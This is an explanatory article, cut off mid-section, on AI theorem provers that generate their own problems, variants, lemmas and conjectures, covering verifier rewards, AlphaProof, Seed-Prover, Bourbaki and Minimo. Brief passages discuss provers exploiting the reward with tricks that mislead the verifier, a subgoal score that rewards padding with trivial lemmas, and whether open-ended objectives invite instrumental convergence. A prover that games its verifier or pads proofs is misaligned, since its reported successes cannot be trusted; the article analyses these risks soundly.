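# AI theorem provers that choose what to prove: self-generated problems, conjectures and open-ended objectives

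## What is a theorem prover rewarded for, and why would it need new problems?

An automated theorem prover is a computer program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described one in 1956, and for most of the time since, people have chosen the statements to prove. In the last few years, provers built on language models (neural networks that generate text) have begun to choose some of the statements themselves. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, can train on altered versions of a hard problem it has to solve. Other systems write their own conjectures, statements that nobody has yet proved, and practise on them. A few select which open questions to attempt. Provers are built this way because of how they learn, which depends on what earns them a reward.

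### A statement, a proof and a yes or no

Many of these provers work in Lean, a language in which people write statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. Programs of this kind go by the name of proof assistants; Isabelle and Rocq are others. Here is a small theorem in Lean with its proof:

```lean
theorem exists_larger (n : Nat) : ∃ m, n < m := by
  refine ⟨n + 1, ?_⟩
  exact Nat.lt_add_one n
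```

The first line states that for every natural number n there is a number m greater than n. Everything after `by` is the proof. It consists of two tactics, which are commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals until none remain. The first tactic sets m to n + 1, which leaves the simpler goal n < n + 1. The second proves that goal with a fact from Lean's library.

A tactic is a program that builds a proof in Lean's underlying logical language, as the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain. Tactics don't have to be trusted, because Lean's kernel checks the finished proof. The kernel is the verifier, the part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof of a given statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines it as containing only the machinery needed to construct expressions of the logical language and check them.

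Acceptance means that the formal statement follows from the declared axioms and the imported library. It does not mean that the statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) centres its survey of the field on this distinction. If the theorem above had ≤ in place of <, the kernel would accept a proof with m = n, and the check would not reveal that the statement had lost its point. According to the Lean reference manual, the check also depends on honest library authors and sound axioms. The manual's newer edition distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead, and recommends extra precautions against the latter. That advice applies to trained provers, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward, including tricks. Lean's keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing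 proof, so a sensible reward counts any proof containing it as a failure.

Turning the verdict into a training signal takes one line. For a statement $s$ and an attempted proof $\pi$,

$$r(s,\pi)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verifier accepts } \pi \text{ as a proof of } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward is 1 if the verifier accepts a proof and 0 otherwise. A prover's average reward on a statement is therefore its pass rate, the share of its attempts that the verifier accepts. The reward does not measure importance or elegance, so a proof that 0 = 0 gets the same reward as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The prover also gets 0 whether a statement is false or is true but too hard for it to prove.

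Jiang and colleagues list DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Leanabell-Prover among the systems trained on whether the proof assistant accepts their proofs. Another method in their survey gives a finer signal by crediting each tactic that Lean accepts as locally valid and marking where the proof first fails. This helps a prover that rarely completes a proof, but a valid step can lead nowhere, and only a check of the whole proof establishes the theorem.

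### Searching, then learning from the successes

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the proof search used by a prover at OpenAI. A language model with 774 million parameters, small by present standards, reads the current goal and proposes eight tactics. Lean runs each of them. The program discards those that produce errors and adds the new goals from the others to a list. It then takes the most promising goal from the list and repeats the process, for up to 512 rounds. If no goals remain on some branch, the search has found a proof.

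This is best-first search, and it needs an estimate of which goal is most promising. The same model supplies it by guessing how long the rest of the proof will be. Polu and colleagues sorted goals into eleven bins: bin 0 for goals that never closed, bin 1 for proofs longer than 20 steps, and bins 2 to 10 for shorter and shorter proofs. If the model gives bin $b$ the probability $p_b(g)$, the goal $g$ has the value

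$$v(g)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=0}^{10} b\,p_b(g),$$

which runs from 0 for a goal that looks hopeless to 1 for one that is almost finished.

A language model suits the job because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. The statement of the theorem above doesn't give n + 1, so the prover has to come up with it, and n + 2 or n² + 1 would also have worked. Unlike a chess player, a prover has no finite list of legal moves to choose from. Many later provers skip the step-by-step search and write whole proofs until the verifier accepts one. Jiang and colleagues report budgets of 25,600 such attempts per problem.

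Search alone leaves the model as it was. Expert iteration alternates search with training, and in the version that Polu and colleagues used it goes like this:

1. Run proof searches with the current model on every statement in a collection. The statements need no proofs attached.
2. Throw away the searches that failed.
3. From the successful ones, take each tactic on the path to the proof as an example to imitate. Record too how far from finished each visited goal was, including the goals that the search opened and never closed, since these teach the model what a poor prospect looks like.
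4. Train a fresh copy of the starting model on everything collected so far, together with steps from human proofs, and go back to the beginning with the result.

The verifier acts as a filter here. Of about 25,000 statements from mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, the prover could prove 17,390 in the first round and 19,476 in the ninth, while its average proof shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0. By the ninth round, more than nine tenths of the training data came from the model's own searches. *Compile to Compress* (2026) still uses this method. Its prover reworks its last failed attempt until it succeeds or its budget runs out, and the sequences that end in success become training data.

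### Why training stalls

Expert iteration learns only from statements that the prover sometimes proves. If its pass rate on a statement is $p$, the chance of at least one accepted proof in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a pass rate of one in a million, 25,600 attempts give a chance of only about 2.5%, and with a pass rate of zero, no number of attempts is enough. A statement that the prover proves every time just yields more proofs of the kind it already writes.

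Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to the reward of each attempt, has the same limits. In a common form of it, the size of an adjustment depends on the difference between an attempt's reward and the average reward over all attempts at the same statement. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, that difference is zero. If a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, the average squared difference is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half of them succeed. A model therefore learns almost nothing from a collection in which every statement is either mastered or far out of reach.

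*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) describes a thought experiment in which a prover trains on 100 theorems with known proofs, plus Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes and has been open since 1742. The prover improves until it can prove the 100 theorems and then stops, because no small change to it makes visible progress on Goldbach. To keep improving, it needs a supply of statements that are just beyond its current ability and help it towards proving the conjecture.

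A chess program that trains by self-play always meets an opponent of its own strength, because it plays against a copy of itself. Polu and colleagues point out that a prover is instead trained on a set of statements, and nothing in the set-up produces an easier statement when one proves too hard. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Dong and Ma later found that expert iteration on its own soon reaches a plateau because so few attempts succeed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) is motivated by the same difficulty with hard problems in general.

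### The statement curriculum of 2022

Polu and colleagues reasoned that self-play essentially provides a curriculum, a sequence of tasks at suitable difficulty, and that people could supply one by hand. They tried this first on inequalities. A program combined well-known inequality theorems, nesting them up to six deep, and produced 5,600 statements without proofs, 100 for each combination of depth and size of expression. The researchers added 100 easy statements with proofs to get the prover started. With retraining between rounds, the prover eventually proved only six of the 800 statements at depth six. A control that ran searches without retraining proved none at that depth, so more searching alone was not enough.

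The larger target was miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal statements split evenly into validation and test sets. Most of the statements come from school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team wrote 327 exercises in Lean by hand, 302 of them from two textbooks for pupils preparing for contests, and added these to the inequalities and the library statements. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) reports that after eight rounds the prover solved 41.2% of miniF2F, compared with an earlier best of 29.3%.

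Those two figures are for the validation half, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Share of miniF2F solved, eight attempts per problem | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier best | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's model before the eight rounds | 35.5% | 31.1% |
| After eight rounds on library statements only | 38.3% | 33.0% |
| After eight rounds with the graded statements added | 41.2% | 34.5% |

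About half of the improvement on the validation half came before the rounds began, from different pre-training, a larger search and the learned estimate of proof length. The graded statements account for about three points on the validation half and one and a half on the test half, and the run that included them also made more search attempts per round. The headline comparison therefore overstates the curriculum's effect, and the inequality experiment is better evidence that a curriculum can work. The system proved only 100 of the 327 handmade exercises, which Polu and colleagues took as a sign that the collection was too thin.

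Provers have since solved all or nearly all of this benchmark. Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 test problems in July 2025, and *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports solving all 244, two of them with the help of a proof in ordinary language. Logical Intelligence reported in August 2026 that its *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which are harder and at undergraduate level. Because these provers used very different budgets and methods, their scores show overall progress but are weak evidence about which techniques produced it.

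In 2022, Polu and colleagues suggested that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating suitable sets of statements. This is the idea in their paper that matters most for later work. If they are right, people or programs have to generate those statements, and 327 handmade exercises will not be enough.

### Translating, altering and inventing problems

The most direct source of new problems is mathematics that people have already written down. A model translates a textbook or competition problem into Lean (autoformalisation), and the prover attempts the result. Jiang and colleagues describe two provers, DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover, that drew training statements from this source. Formalising problems by hand is slow. *Conjecturing* (Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than eight hours for an expert to formalise a single olympiad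 problem. Automatic translation is faster but can change a problem's meaning. This matters less for training, because a mistranslated statement can still be a good exercise, but it matters a great deal when someone claims that the system solved the original problem.

A second possibility is to alter existing formal statements to produce variants. The program Alchemy does this to library theorems using symbolic rules. To build a new benchmark, *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) used a language model to write five variants of each miniF2F test problem and kept two. AlphaProof's variants of a single hard problem are another example. A variant takes its subject from the original statement, so a person's choice of problem still shapes what the prover works on.

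A system can also invent problems without starting from existing ones. The system in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) includes a conjecturer, a model that writes new statements, and steers it towards statements that are hard for the current prover but still provable by it. The inequality generator of 2022 falls somewhere between altering and inventing. It produced the individual statements itself, but people wrote the procedure it followed and chose the settings that controlled difficulty.

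Altered and invented statements may be false. The binary reward does not distinguish a false statement from a hard one, but a prover can also try to prove the negation. In Chung and colleagues' system, a verified proof of the negation marks a proposed lemma as wrong, and the system then repairs or drops it.

"Conjecturing" has a second meaning in this literature. Many competition problems ask for an answer ("find all real x with x² − 4x = 0"), and the formal statement must include that answer before a prover can start. Sivakumar and colleagues call guessing the answer conjecturing. They stress that it is a different skill from proving, and that a bad guess can sometimes still lead to an accepted proof. For example, someone who guesses x = 0 and formalises only the claim that 0 is a solution can prove it, but the answer is incomplete because 4 is also a solution. The stronger claim that {0}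 is the whole set of solutions has no proof.

In their tests on 457 problems, GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, wrote formal statements that correctly contained the answer in 78.8% of cases when given the answer, and in 26.7% when it had to find the answer itself. Guessing an answer completes a problem that somebody else has posed, but a conjecturer for a self-made curriculum has to produce the problem.

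### A goal that a proof completes

A binary reward arguably gives a prover a goal that a proof completes. Suppose that a prover receives one statement and that a fixed verifier scores its attempts, 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else. Once the verifier accepts a proof, the score is at its maximum, and a second proof, more computing power or influence over other people's decisions would not raise it. If this argument is right, such a prover would be a poor fit for the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

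The argument holds the verifier and the problem constant. A prover that chooses its own problems keeps the verifier, and a proof still completes each problem it attempts. But there is always another statement to write, and the verifier does not determine which one comes next. Does such a system have an objective on which it can always score higher, or only a longer list of goals, each of which a proof completes?

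## How does a prover train on variants of one hard problem?

AlphaProof learned to prove theorems in a training run that lasted weeks. For its hardest problems, it then trains again on variants of the one statement it has to prove. DeepMind's researchers call this stage test-time reinforcement learning. (An unrelated method with a similar name has no proof checker and rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.) The two stages work in much the same way and differ mainly in where the statements come from.

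### The main loop

AlphaProof's first stage resembles the expert iteration of Polu and colleagues but uses thousands of times more statements. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a specially trained version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose language model, translated about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the later journal article, reports 80 million formal statements. If both figures describe the same collection, each problem yielded about 80 formal versions on average.

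Some of those versions do not match the original problem and are in effect unintended variants of it. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, a blogger's account of the system, notes that these mistranslations did no harm in training.

The prover is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an agent inspired by AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. According to the article's supplement, the network first trained on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), then on 300,000 examples from mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the next tactic.

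The network then trained by reinforcement learning. At each goal it samples six tactics and estimates how good the resulting position is. AlphaZero's search uses these estimates differently from the best-first search of 2022, making many passes, called simulations, through the tree of goals found so far. Each pass favors branches that have looked promising but gives a bonus to rarely visited ones, so one misleading estimate does not keep the search from exploring a good branch. When the verifier accepts a proof, the network trains on it, which slightly improves the prover for the next search.

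AlphaProof also tries to disprove statements, which helps it distinguish false statements from merely hard ones. The supplement lists a "disprove rate" of 50% for the main loop, which presumably means that half of the searches try to prove the negation.

### Which statement to attempt next

With 80 million statements, AlphaProof needs a rule for spending its searches. A component called the matchmaker applies one. It gives each statement a weight according to its status: 1.0 for "interesting", 0.1 for undecided, 0.001 for fully proved and 0 for disproved. If the matchmaker draws statements in proportion to their weights, the chance of choosing statement $s$ is

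$$P(s)=\frac{w(s)}{\sum_{s'}w(s')}.$$

Suppose a collection of 1,000 statements has 100 that are interesting, 400 undecided, 450 fully proved and 50 disproved. The total weight is 100 + 40 + 0.45 + 0 = 140.45, so about 71% of searches go to the interesting statements, 28% to the undecided ones and 0.3% to the proved ones.

Hubert and colleagues do not define "interesting" in the supplement. The other three labels (undecided, fully proved and disproved) all describe how past attempts turned out, so the most natural reading is that an interesting statement is one the prover has proved on some attempts and failed to prove on others. This reading also fits two further settings, "trust counts" of 8 and 12, which look like the number of results needed before a label is settled. Such statements are also the ones a prover learns from. On this reading, "interesting" means "worth practising now" and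 does not measure mathematical worth. Even a beautiful theorem would lose the label once the prover had mastered it.

The matchmaker also sets the search budget for each attempt. In the main loop, the first search on a statement gets 250 simulations, and each failure multiplies the budget by 1.17 until it reaches a cap of 16,000 after 27 failures. Undecided statements therefore get few attempts, but each is longer than the last until the cap.

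### The loop around one problem

The second stage is for the most difficult problems. Hubert and colleagues say that it generates "millions of related problem variants", and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) sets out the order of events. For a target $T$:

1. AlphaProof generates a large set of variants $V_T$.
2. The prover attempts the variants and $T$ itself.
3. Every accepted proof becomes training material, and problems that keep failing get larger searches.
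4. The improved prover goes back to step 2, until it proves $T$ or the computing budget is gone.

The changes to the network apply to that target only, as Lemmata notes, so each hard problem ends up with its own specialised prover.

According to the supplement, a quarter of the training data at this stage comes from mathlib proofs and from samples produced by the main-loop model, although the lectures describe the data as only the target and its variants. In the main loop, the comparable share is a tenth, all from mathlib. Presumably the older material keeps the network from forgetting general skills while it practises on a narrow set of problems. The search budget also grows faster than in the main loop. It starts at 125 simulations and doubles with each failure, reaching 16,000 after seven failures.

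AlphaProof probably chooses among variants by the same rule as among the 80 million statements. The test-time column has only dashes for the matchmaker's four weights, but it also has a dash for the batch size, the number of examples in one training step. Every training run needs a batch size, so the dash probably means "unchanged".

DeepMind disclosed little about the variants when it announced the system. Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, reports some examples from a podcast interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. They included the same claim for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some bound. Mathematicians also try such special cases when they are stuck.

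It is unclear whether the variant generator is trained too. The supplement lists training settings for the prover and selection settings for the matchmaker, but none for a generator. This is only weak evidence that DeepMind did not train the generator, because a supplement can omit things. A fixed generator would produce a range of variants and leave the matchmaker to sort them by how the proof attempts turn out, whereas a generator rewarded when its variants led to a proof of the target would learn which variants help, as reward-trained conjecturers do in some other systems.

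*Pythagoras-Prover* trains on altered versions of thousands of known formal statements, without requiring a verified proof for each one. These variants are meant to build general skill, so that the prover depends less on how any one statement is worded. The resulting model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems in 32 attempts each, compared with 82.4% for a DeepSeek prover about 167 times its size. AlphaProof's variants are instead meant to help it prove one target problem, and most are no longer useful once that problem is solved.

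### Why not just search for longer?

The same computing time could go into more searches with an unchanged network, but Rute objects that separate searches don't share what they find. If a prover samples a thousand proofs independently, the last attempt gains nothing from the others. A tree search does a little better because different branches share their opening steps, but work on a difficult goal in one branch doesn't help with a similar goal in another. Training does help, because it makes a tactic that worked on one goal more likely to be chosen for similar goals.

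Training on the target alone would not do this, because a prover learns nothing while every attempt fails. Variants supply the successes.

A worked example shows how these successes could carry over. The supplement includes AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. For real numbers $a\ge b\ge c\ge d>0$ with $a+b+c+d=1$, the task is to prove

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d<1.$$

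The variants in the table are illustrations, and AlphaProof is not known to have used them. Each variant keeps the conditions on $a,b,c,d$ unless the table says otherwise.

| Variant | How it differs from the target | What a proof or disproof could teach |
|---|---|---|
| $(a+2b)\,a^a b^b<1$ for $a\ge b>0$, $a+b=1$ | Two variables in place of four | The whole plan of the proof, in a smaller setting |
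| $a^a b^b c^c d^d\le a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2$ | Keeps only the awkward powers and bounds them | A library theorem about weighted averages gets rid of variable exponents |
| $(a+2b+3c+4d)(a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2)<1$ | Squares replace the powers | Which hints Lean's tactic for polynomial inequalities needs |
| The target without $a\ge b\ge c\ge d$ | Drops a condition and becomes false | The proof has to use the ordering |

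The last variant fails at $a=b=c=0.01$, $d=0.97$, where the left side is about 3.3. The second and third are true. Multiplying the second by the positive number $a+2b+3c+4d$ and then applying the third proves the target.

AlphaProof's proof does this in two tactics. The first applies the library theorem that a weighted geometric mean is at most the weighted arithmetic mean, with $a,b,c,d$ as both the numbers and their weights. The second, `nlinarith`, proves the remaining polynomial inequality using a few supplied facts, including some about the cubes of differences such as $a-b$.

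Suppose an untrained prover finds each of these two tactics once in a thousand tries, independently. It then proves the target about once in a million attempts, which is the hopeless case from the previous section. But it proves the second and third variants about once in a thousand attempts each, so 25,600 attempts at either one yield about 26 proofs to learn from. If training on those proofs raises its chance of finding each tactic to one in ten, it will prove the target about once in a hundred attempts, even though it has never seen a proof of the target.

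In this example, some of the difficulty has moved from proving the problem to writing the variants. Writing the second variant already requires the idea of comparing the powers with a sum of squares, which is most of the solution. Reducing four variables to two requires no insight, but it helps less directly. Generating millions of variants gets around this, because nobody has to know beforehand which of them contains the useful idea.

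### What the extra training achieved

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past olympiad problems (formal-imo) and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates (putnam-test). They measured computing in time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. One TPU-day is one chip running for a day, so a large cluster can do 500 TPU-days of computing quickly.

| Share of problems solved | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | Test-time training, 500 TPU-days |
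|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad: algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad: combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Olympiad: number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam: algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam: analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam: geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam: linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
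| Putnam: number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

The budgets are per problem. Fifty TPU-days is 100 times as much computing as 12 TPU-hours, and 500 TPU-days is 1,000 times as much. The table has no figures for search without training at the two larger budgets, so it doesn't separate the effect of training on variants from that of the extra computing.

In olympiad algebra, increasing search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a 360-fold increase, added 8.3 percentage points, or about 3 for every tenfold increase. Moving to 50 TPU-days of test-time training added 14.8 points, or about 7 for every tenfold increase. On this rough comparison, training seems to have done something in algebra that more search would not. The clearest case is linear algebra, where gains from search had practically stopped, with results moving from 16.5% to 16.7%, and training then raised them to 27.8% and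 38.9%.

In Olympiad number theory, by contrast, search gained almost 9 points per tenfold increase in budget, while the move to training added only 4.5. A longer search might therefore have done as well as training, though search gains tend to shrink as budgets grow. The Putnam geometry score even fell, from 39.5% to 30.0%. The 39.5% may be an error, because it follows a figure of only 4.3% and is identical to the number-theory figure in the same row of the supplement.

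According to Rute, Kohli said that earlier approaches could not solve the 2024 contest problems even with months of computing. Rute took this as a sign that learning from variants was AlphaProof's main advance, but Kohli's claim is a developer's statement reported secondhand. Running plain search for 500 TPU-days would test the claim. Training on unrelated problems for the same time would show whether the variants matter or whether any further training helps.

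At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Google DeepMind ran the training loop during the contest. The solutions took between a few minutes and three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

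Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, where the supplement also shows the lowest rates. According to a passage of the article quoted in the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers for the problems that needed one, and the right answer was among them every time. Gemini therefore supplied part of the target for those problems, and AlphaProof had to sort the candidates by proving or disproving them. This means a wrong guess at the answer did not cause the failure on Problem 5, which concerns a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters.

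Lemmata offers a better explanation for Problem 5. The problem asks for a strategy that always works, and DeepMind's researchers apparently needed more than a day to express it in Lean. Variants of a statement that is awkward to formalise are likely to be awkward too, so practising on them may not help the prover much.

Test-time training is also limited by the computing and labour it needs. Ramón López de Mántaras, an AI researcher, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) that a hard problem can take several days of computing, as well as expert labour to formalise it. *NanoProof* (2026) describes an ordinary prover that was trained with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing and solves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems in 16 attempts each. But miniF2F problems are much easier than those for which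 DeepMind reserved test-time training.

### Lemmas and subgoals in place of variants

Most later provers also invent statements related to a target, but as steps towards its proof. A variant can be useful without appearing in the final proof, whereas a lemma or subgoal is useful only if it appears there or shows that an approach does not work.

*Seed-Prover* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, makes both. During training, a component called the proposer writes easier variants of problems too hard to prove in a single pass, and these join the training set. Its developers leave out any problem the prover solves in more than a quarter of its attempts. At that rate, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds about 90% of the time, so further practice would add little. This cutoff serves a similar purpose to AlphaProof's weights, although people set it in advance.

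The prover chooses its own lemmas when it tries to prove a theorem. Its training combines the usual binary reward with a penalty that pushes it to state lemmas before it attempts the main theorem. The training prompts include proved lemmas, failed lemmas and summaries of earlier attempts, which prepares the model to use such notes later. This weakens Rute's argument for training at test time, at least a little, because a model can pass lessons from one attempt to the next through its prompt without changing the network.

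The American start-up Harmonic built Aristotle, a system that also feeds proved lemmas back into later reasoning. *Aristotle* (2025) compares it with Seed-Prover. Both systems divide problems into lemmas and conjectures, and both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with formal proofs. Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Aristotle builds the proof one step at a time in a tree search guided by a model that reasons in ordinary language. The mathematical ideas therefore come largely from informal reasoning, and Lean checks whether they are correct.

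*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) gives a similar role to a "sketch model", which links a proof in ordinary language to Lean code. The paper also describes a limit that applies to every method in this section. Contest problems are designed to be solvable without reading any particular research paper, whereas progress in research usually depends on combining results from many papers. If a proof needs a theorem that the model has never seen, practising on restatements of the target problem is a slow way to find it.

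In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), a language model drafts the outline of a proof, and AlphaProof attempts the subgoals that the outline leaves open. One example starts from a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about sums of two numbers, the first written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the second with only 0s and 1s in base 4. He asked whether, for all large N, these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N.

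The language model is given its earlier outlines, each with an Elo rating like a chess player's and a report from AlphaProof. For one outline, whose answer to the question was "no", AlphaProof had proved three of the five goals. People chose the question, the language model chose the five goals, and AlphaProof's results affect which five the language model tries next.

Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Bourbaki*, turn this kind of partial credit into a formula. Their system keeps a stack of goals with the target $g_0$ at the bottom. At any point the model can add a new subgoal, which Lean must be able to read as a statement, and the system works on whichever goal is on top, $g_t$. The search aims to maximise the expected value of

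$$\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(R(s_t,g_0)+\lambda R(s_t,g_t)\bigr),$$

where $R$ is 1 if the proof so far, $s_t$, settles the goal and 0 otherwise. The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much a subgoal counts compared with the target.

Two existing 7-billion-parameter provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina, write the subgoals and tactics without further training. Zimmer and colleagues score each position by combining its depth in the proof with the number of subgoals already proved.

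Bourbaki solved 26 of 658 PutnamBench problems with 512 samples per problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 alone solved 23 with 1,024. At 128 samples per problem, adding the subgoal search to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 raised its total from 15 to 23. Adding the search to STP, an older prover, solved only one more problem at each of two sample budgets. Larger systems have long since beaten these scores, but the comparison at equal budgets is cleaner than AlphaProof's because only the subgoals change, while the network and the number of samples stay the same.

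Unlike a reward for the target alone, the formula can reward a search for proving trivial lemmas. Suppose $\gamma=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and the search stops when it proves the target. A direct proof scores 1.1: 1 for the target and 0.1 for the goal on top of the stack, which is the same statement. A search that first proves a dozen trivial lemmas collects 1.2 before making any progress. This does limited harm in Bourbaki because the models do not learn from the score and the search ends after at most 512 rounds. A model trained on such a score would be rewarded for writing easy lemmas, so its designers would need a way to distinguish useful lemmas from padding.

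## How do a conjecturer and a prover train each other?

Systems that train a conjecturer reward it only for statements that the prover can prove but usually fails to, because rewarding every provable statement would encourage trivial ones. As the prover improves, it proves those statements more often, so the conjecturer has to write harder ones to keep earning the reward. Minimo (2024) starts this process from axioms alone, while STP (2025) starts from a language model already trained on formal mathematics.

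### Two earlier designs

*Designing Game of Theorems*, the source of the thought experiment about Goldbach's conjecture, also proposed a remedy. For a target conjecture $T$, it goes like this:

1. Make two slightly altered copies of the prover, A and B.
2. Give each copy a long time to search for a proof of $T$. Both will probably fail, but each will prove some of the subgoals that its search runs into. Each copy also attaches a value to every subgoal it proves, according to how important its own search rated that subgoal for $T$.
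3. Let A try to prove B's subgoals and B try to prove A's.
4. Add up the values of the subgoals that each copy proved, using the values its opponent attached. The copy with the larger total wins.
5. Alter the winner to make a new pair and go back to step 2, until some copy proves $T$.

Each prover acts as the conjecturer for the other. The paper proposes this design but reports no experiment. Its weakness is that the values come from provers that can't prove $T$, so a subgoal with a high value may not help prove it. Minimo and STP instead rely mainly on a statement's difficulty, which a program can measure by running the prover.

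*Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (Wang and Deng, 2020) presents MetaGen, a generator that writes theorems together with their proofs. It works in Metamath, a proof language whose only rule of inference is to replace the variables in a known theorem with expressions. MetaGen applies known theorems in this way and joins their proofs. For example, suppose it has one proof that $x^2=1$ and $x>0$ imply $x=1$, and another that $x^3>0$ implies $x>0$. Joining them gives a proof that $x^3>0$ and $x^2=1$ imply $x=1$.

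MetaGen generates every theorem together with a proof, so no prover has to search for one. This is much easier than proving a given theorem, because the generator doesn't have to reach a particular theorem. However, a theorem with a false hypothesis, such as 1 = 2, is valid whatever it concludes, and a prover learns nothing from it. MetaGen therefore accepts a new hypothesis only if the same expression already occurs in an existing proof.

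MetaGen's generator learns to write theorems that resemble human ones. Where human proofs exist, it imitates their steps. Where only the statements exist, a second network learns to distinguish human theorems from generated ones, and the generator is rewarded for theorems that this network classifies as human. The extra theorems improved the prover, but the generator's training does not depend on what the prover can already do, so the generated theorems can be far too easy or far too hard for it.

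### Minimo: conjectures from the axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* treats mathematics as a game with intrinsic rewards, in which the players choose their own goals. Its system, Minimo, uses a single neural network to write conjectures, choose proof steps and estimate how likely a position is to lead to a proof. The network has about 8.5 million parameters, which is tiny by language-model standards. It starts with random weights and is not trained on any existing mathematical text. Minimo works in Peano, a small proof language whose logic is roughly a subset of Lean's.

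A random network that writes freely would produce gibberish. Minimo prevents this with a program that uses the language's typing rules to work out, at each point, which continuations can still lead to a well-formed statement. The network chooses only among those. After "2 + 1 =", for example, the right-hand side must be a natural number, so the program allows 0, a successor, a sum or a product, but not a second equation. Every finished conjecture is therefore well-formed, though it could easily be false. Minimo discards conjectures that are still unfinished after 150 tokens, which are fewer than a tenth of the total.

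One round of training has five steps:

1. The network receives a request for a "hard" statement and writes 200 conjectures under the typing rules.
2. A tree search of the same family as AlphaProof's takes each conjecture and tries to prove it, with a budget of 1,000 expansions (new positions that the search opens). Peano offers a finite list of possible actions at each position, so the network only has to rank them. The output is a proof or a tree of positions that never reached one.
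3. A program turns the trees into training examples. Each step of a successful proof becomes an example of a good choice. Positions that led to the proof get the value 1, and a random selection of other positions gets 0. Hindsight relabeling extracts further proofs, including some from failed searches.
4. The program grades every statement that now has a proof as "hard", "easy" or "trivial" for the current prover.
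5. The network trains on all of this. The proof steps improve its choice of actions, the values improve its estimates, and the statements with their grades teach it what a hard but provable conjecture looks like. The next round begins with the updated network.

The grade comes from the probability that the current network gives to the proof. If the proof takes actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$ at positions $s_1,\dots,s_k$, its log-likelihood is

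$$\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(a_i\mid s_i),$$

where $p(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of choosing action $a_i$ at position $s_i$. A lower value means a harder proof. If the network gives the three steps of a proof probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then $\ell=\log 0.01\approx-4.6$. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, $\ell$ rises to about −0.7, and the same theorem has become much easier for this prover. The measure is cheap because it needs only the proof and no new search, and it tracks the number of search rounds that the prover takes to find the proof.

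Minimo then ranks the proofs in the batch by log-likelihood and labels the lowest 10% hard, the next 40% easy and the top 50% trivial. Because the grades are relative, the conjecturer always has some hard examples to imitate, however strong the prover becomes. But a batch of statements that are all easy to prove also has a hardest 10%, so the grades alone can't keep the conjectures difficult.

### Learning from a failed search

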